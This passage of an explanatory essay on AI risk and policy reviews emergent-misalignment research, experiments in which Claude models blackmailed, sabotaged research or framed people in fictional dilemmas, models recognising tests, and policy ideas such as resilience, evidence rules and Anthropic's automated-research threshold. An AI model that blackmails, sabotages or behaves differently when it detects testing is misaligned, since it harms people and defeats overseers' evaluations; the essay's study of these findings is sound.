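These experiments used different models, questions and scoring, so only large differences between their results mean much. Gupta and colleagues also found that the measured rate for one set of answers could range from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model judged them and where the threshold was set. The original 5.9% is therefore uncertain, but the rates for bad advice are too high for the choice of judge or threshold to explain.

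Wang and colleagues found a partial explanation and a remedy within months. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found patterns corresponding to characters. Strengthening one, a "toxic persona", made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar patterns in other models to web pages about villains and domination.

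Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The less similar a question was, the less evil the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 in 12 settings. They grouped up to 20 questions at a time and reported results from each model's best-performing layer, so a prediction for a single question would be less accurate. Models simply told to be evil showed no such pattern. Changing only the format of the fine-tuning data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average.

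If Li and colleagues are right, a developer could predict roughly where misalignment will spread before training a model. That would count as foresight, but it depends on measurements of an actual model, and nobody knew to make them until Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. A year and a half after that discovery, researchers still disagree about the mechanism, although they have had a working remedy for most of that time.

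### Does alignment training carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues tested this directly by trying to stop Claude from misbehaving in the fictional dilemmas. They first tried the obvious method, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI refuses to do wrong. The table shows average misbehaviour across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A *token* is a word or part of a word.

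| Additional training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI refuses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data looked much less like the tests, since the AI had no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. But training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. It also produced the best results in a broader audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on test-like data improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved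 far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

A developer who trains on cases like the test can therefore end up worse informed, because the test no longer reveals the fault. Advice data also did little good unless the reasoning in it was good. Claude produced the advice by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

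Other ways of improving the model's general picture of AI also improved its behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories related to blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI got a different result with a similar method. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but that the effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason. Documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference in realistic tests. The companies used different models, documents and tests, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

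The same training can even have different effects on different models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained two models on different documents about the values the models were supposed to have, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values, which no one could have predicted from the alignment training alone.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic about alignment training in general in December 2026. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some training carries over well, but it suggests that such training is still the exception, even at Anthropic, which found it.

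### What each side can claim

People who favour early preparation can point out that theorists described reward hacking and resistance to shutdown years before language models showed either. The theorists' ideas also helped researchers decide what to test, since nobody would write a test scenario in which an AI faces shutdown without suspecting that it might resist. But predictions about "sufficiently powerful" systems are hard to refute, as are warnings with no stated limit. Theory also gave developers little help in choosing a remedy. For example, nobody had deduced from it that teaching a model to give good advice would stop it from blackmailing people.

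Advocates of build and learn can credit their approach with nearly all the remedies that work, and AI may now find remedies faster than people do. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude searched for fixes to ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and violations of privacy. It improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. If that speed continues, developers will need less warning to correct a fault. However, better scores on target benchmarks are the kind of evidence that proved misleading in the experiments with test-like dilemmas.

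Training sometimes carries over from one situation to another in the same model and sometimes doesn't. The failures mean developers can't assume that it will carry over to a far more capable model, but the successes count against assuming that it won't. The essay *Returning to ARC* argues that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and controlling AI typically expect those methods to eventually fail, and that nobody knows when. It says they could plausibly all fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

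Kutasov and colleagues have used their methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods will work on more capable models. Developers could gather such evidence by recording, before training each new model, which fixes they expect to keep working, and then checking whether they did.

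## Policies that do not depend on an exact forecast

Nobody knows yet whether today's fixes will work on much more capable models, but companies are already building those models and governments have to decide how to respond. People on several sides of the debate have therefore proposed measures that should make sense whichever forecast turns out to be right.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme

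In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and rely mainly on resilience to protect people from catastrophe. Governments would still act before any harm occurred, but they would try to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong instead of preventing one predicted disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor group their proposed measures partly by whether the measures would still help if their own view of AI is wrong.

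| Aim | Examples | If superintelligent AI is coming after all |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Fund research on AI risks, make developers of high-stakes systems disclose more, hire technical experts into government | Still useful |
| Detect and block particular harms | Early-warning systems, accident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, AI tools for people who defend software | Still useful |
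| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Encourage competition and open models, divide regulation among several agencies | Might make the AI harder to control |

They would put many defences where the harm occurs instead of inside the AI model. A model asked to write an email usually can't tell whether the email is part of a scam, so they would rely on the filters in email services and web browsers. Those filters work whichever model the scammer uses, including models nobody has built yet.

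Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting development would undermine these policies. They object mainly to *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few developers. The cost of training a model with a given level of ability falls every year, so governments would find nonproliferation harder and harder to enforce. Many products would also depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows. If somebody leaked a restricted model, people would face it with defences they had never had to use.

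This is a good argument against licensing a handful of companies indefinitely. It is weaker against a short pause that applies to everyone, because defenders could keep using existing models. It is also conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor write that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology, and they acknowledge that open models may be the mistake if it doesn't. Most of their programme doesn't depend on a forecast, but their support for open models and their opposition to restrictions do.

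### Harm that nobody recovers from

The obvious reply is that resilience requires somebody to be left to recover, which is why even Wildavsky made an exception for such cases.

Resilience still has some use despite this reply, because some of the same measures could stop a catastrophe before it became irreversible. An AI system that set out to kill people would need a means, such as a pathogen or control of vital infrastructure. Both are harder to obtain if DNA suppliers check their orders and utilities secure their networks, whether the attacker is a person or a machine. How much this helps depends on how capable the AI is. Yudkowsky would expect a superintelligent system to find a route that nobody had thought to defend.

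Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening within a decade is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the uncertainty about AI is closer to the uncertainty about nuclear war. This seems right about whether a catastrophe will happen, since that depends partly on what people decide to do. Research could still settle narrower questions, such as whether a particular training method produces models that hide their goals.

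The critic still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason. The critic argues that if AI is *not* a normal technology, it is especially important not to slow defensive work while adversaries improve their attacks.

### How much evidence regulation should require

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts help to write. Its 2026 edition describes an *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and which safeguards work arrives slowly. Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act on weak evidence, but may leave people exposed if they wait for strong evidence. The Collingridge dilemma is similar, but it concerns how hard a technology becomes to change rather than how late the evidence comes.

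In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also warns that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Waiting for more test results may therefore not improve the evidence much.

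Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025) that governments should not demand too much evidence before they regulate. They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argued that the available evidence on AI is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose and pay for much of the research, and researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. A government that insists on strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect unprecedented harms, even if nobody is trying to mislead it.

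The point about skewed evidence is more persuasive than the history. By the mid-1960s scientists already had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophe. The tobacco case shows that an industry can misuse calls for evidence, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling.

Casper and his co-authors want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. Written risk assessments would also give companies a reason to be careful, because a court could later see what they had known.

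In "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", published in *Science* the same year, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that evidence should guide AI rules, but agreed that governments must also help create that evidence. They recommended incentives for testing models before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

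The two proposals are closer than their titles suggest. A reporting rule can be justified with little evidence of danger, because its purpose is to find out whether there is any danger and it restricts companies much less than a ban. It is harder to decide how strong the evidence must be before a government stops a company from training or releasing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about the burden of proof would set that standard high, while Casper and his co-authors warn that a high standard leaves some risks out. Neither paper specifies how much evidence would be enough. To help resolve this, Bommasani and others had proposed in 2024 that experts agree in advance which policy should follow from which finding.

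### Rules with a threshold set in advance

A threshold rule, sometimes called an *if-then commitment*, specifies what must happen once a measurable quantity reaches a set level. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

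People who disagree about the future can agree on such a rule. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is fifty years away expects the rule to impose no burden for a long time, while someone who expects it next year expects the rule to provide protection then. But the measure has to track the danger. Operations are easy to count, but as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer of them. A test of dangerous abilities measures the danger more directly but is harder to make reliable.

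The rule also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a town closes its flood gates when the river reaches three metres. If the gates take six hours to close and the river can rise a metre in that time, the town has to act on a forecast of the river's level or lower the trigger to two metres. With the lower trigger, the town doesn't need a new forecast for each storm, but it still has to estimate in advance how fast the river can rise.

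### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic faced this problem in November 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Models meet it if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if progress accelerates dramatically. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and it must be plausible that automation explains much of the increase and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

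Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a year of ordinary progress multiplies computing power by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate would give a factor of 9², or 81, in a year.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and public reports that outsiders review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap, though Anthropic calls those goals public goals, not hard commitments.

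Once the threshold is met, Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary, but only when it clearly leads every competitor or when its relevant competitors all have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Before February 2026, its policy required adequate safeguards whatever other companies did. Anthropic says it changed the policy because, if only careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace.

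The measurements were very close to the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported in August that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version of that report, calculated that its figures implied 1.97. In Anthropic's example, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is the difference between a factor of 76 and a factor of 81 in a year, which is surely too small for anyone to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

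METR published a broader assessment on 5 November, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on staff interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

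On 9 November Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, it announced that the company had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

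Anthropic had a good reason to let expectations count. It acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is finished. If a company needs six months of results to be sure its pace has doubled, it will make a year's worth of progress at its old pace before it acts.

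But an expectation about future models is a forecast, and outsiders can't check this one. Anthropic did not state in the filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so nobody will be able to tell whether the prediction came true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. The threshold was supposed to be acceptable to people who disagreed about forecasts, but now they have to trust a forecast they can't see. They can't decide whether to trust it by looking at Anthropic's incentives, because the announcement commits the company to costly work but may also impress investors.

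This forecast is still much better grounded than an estimate of extinction by 2100, because it looks a short way ahead and Anthropic has detailed data on its own recent progress. Removing the words "or expect" wouldn't eliminate prediction, because Anthropic would still have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers found parts of the policy unclear, and revised it again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

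The announcement also leaves it unclear which promises now apply. Anthropic promised outside review and possible delay for *models* that cross the threshold, but it has announced that the company crossed the threshold, while its newest model apparently did not. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder precautions. As with the flood gates, someone would have to estimate how much earlier to set them, but a false alarm would do less harm.

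### Where the positions overlap

In November 2025, authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint statement. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, agreed that AI will behave mostly like a normal technology unless and until much stronger general AI arrives. They expected it to have about as large an economic effect as the internet. They also gave two dated expectations:

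- Existing benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028, meaning that scores will get too close to the maximum to show further progress. High scores won't mean that AI can do the corresponding jobs.
- AI will go on failing at some routine tasks, and will remain unfit for settings that demand very high reliability, through at least 2029.

The prediction about benchmarks seems likely to be right, since scores on three of the tests in the AI Digest survey had passed 70% by the end of 2025. The prediction about reliability will be harder to judge, because people can disagree about which tasks are routine.

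The two groups agreed on a surprising amount of policy. They accepted that alignment is unsolved, so developers can't rely on training alone to make AI safe. They wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, make developers more open, and have independent auditors check them. They also wanted governments to be able to track AI progress, and to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. The Anthropic case shows how far governments are from having that ability. The outside monitor was a nonprofit that the company had invited in, and the company could decide which evidence the public saw.

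Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues argue that waiting for experts to agree is "not viable", because the disagreement may last until events settle it. They think governments should prepare for general AI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They favour spending on things that would be useful in many scenarios, such as technical experts in government and independent tests of AI systems.

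They would time other measures according to the problem. Security rules should apply before companies release AI systems and should depend on what those systems can demonstrably do. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait until people start losing jobs, but governments must start setting up retraining and better unemployment insurance earlier because both take years.

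Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI can complete weeks-long software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against treating such signs as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to remain useful for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think people can't specify the right thresholds or responses far enough ahead. This is a reasonable worry, but supporters of if-then commitments want to prevent warning signs from being ignored, and a sign that only leads to another discussion is easy to ignore.

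Measures that help in every scenario still cost money, and governments can't decide how much to spend on them without some idea of how likely each scenario is. Sarma and colleagues reject the simple argument that being unprepared is always worse than being overprepared, because it could justify almost any amount of precaution. Badly designed rules can favour large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if general AI arrives within a few years, many of their own proposals won't be ready in time, so they recommend starting now with the ones that governments can carry out quickly.
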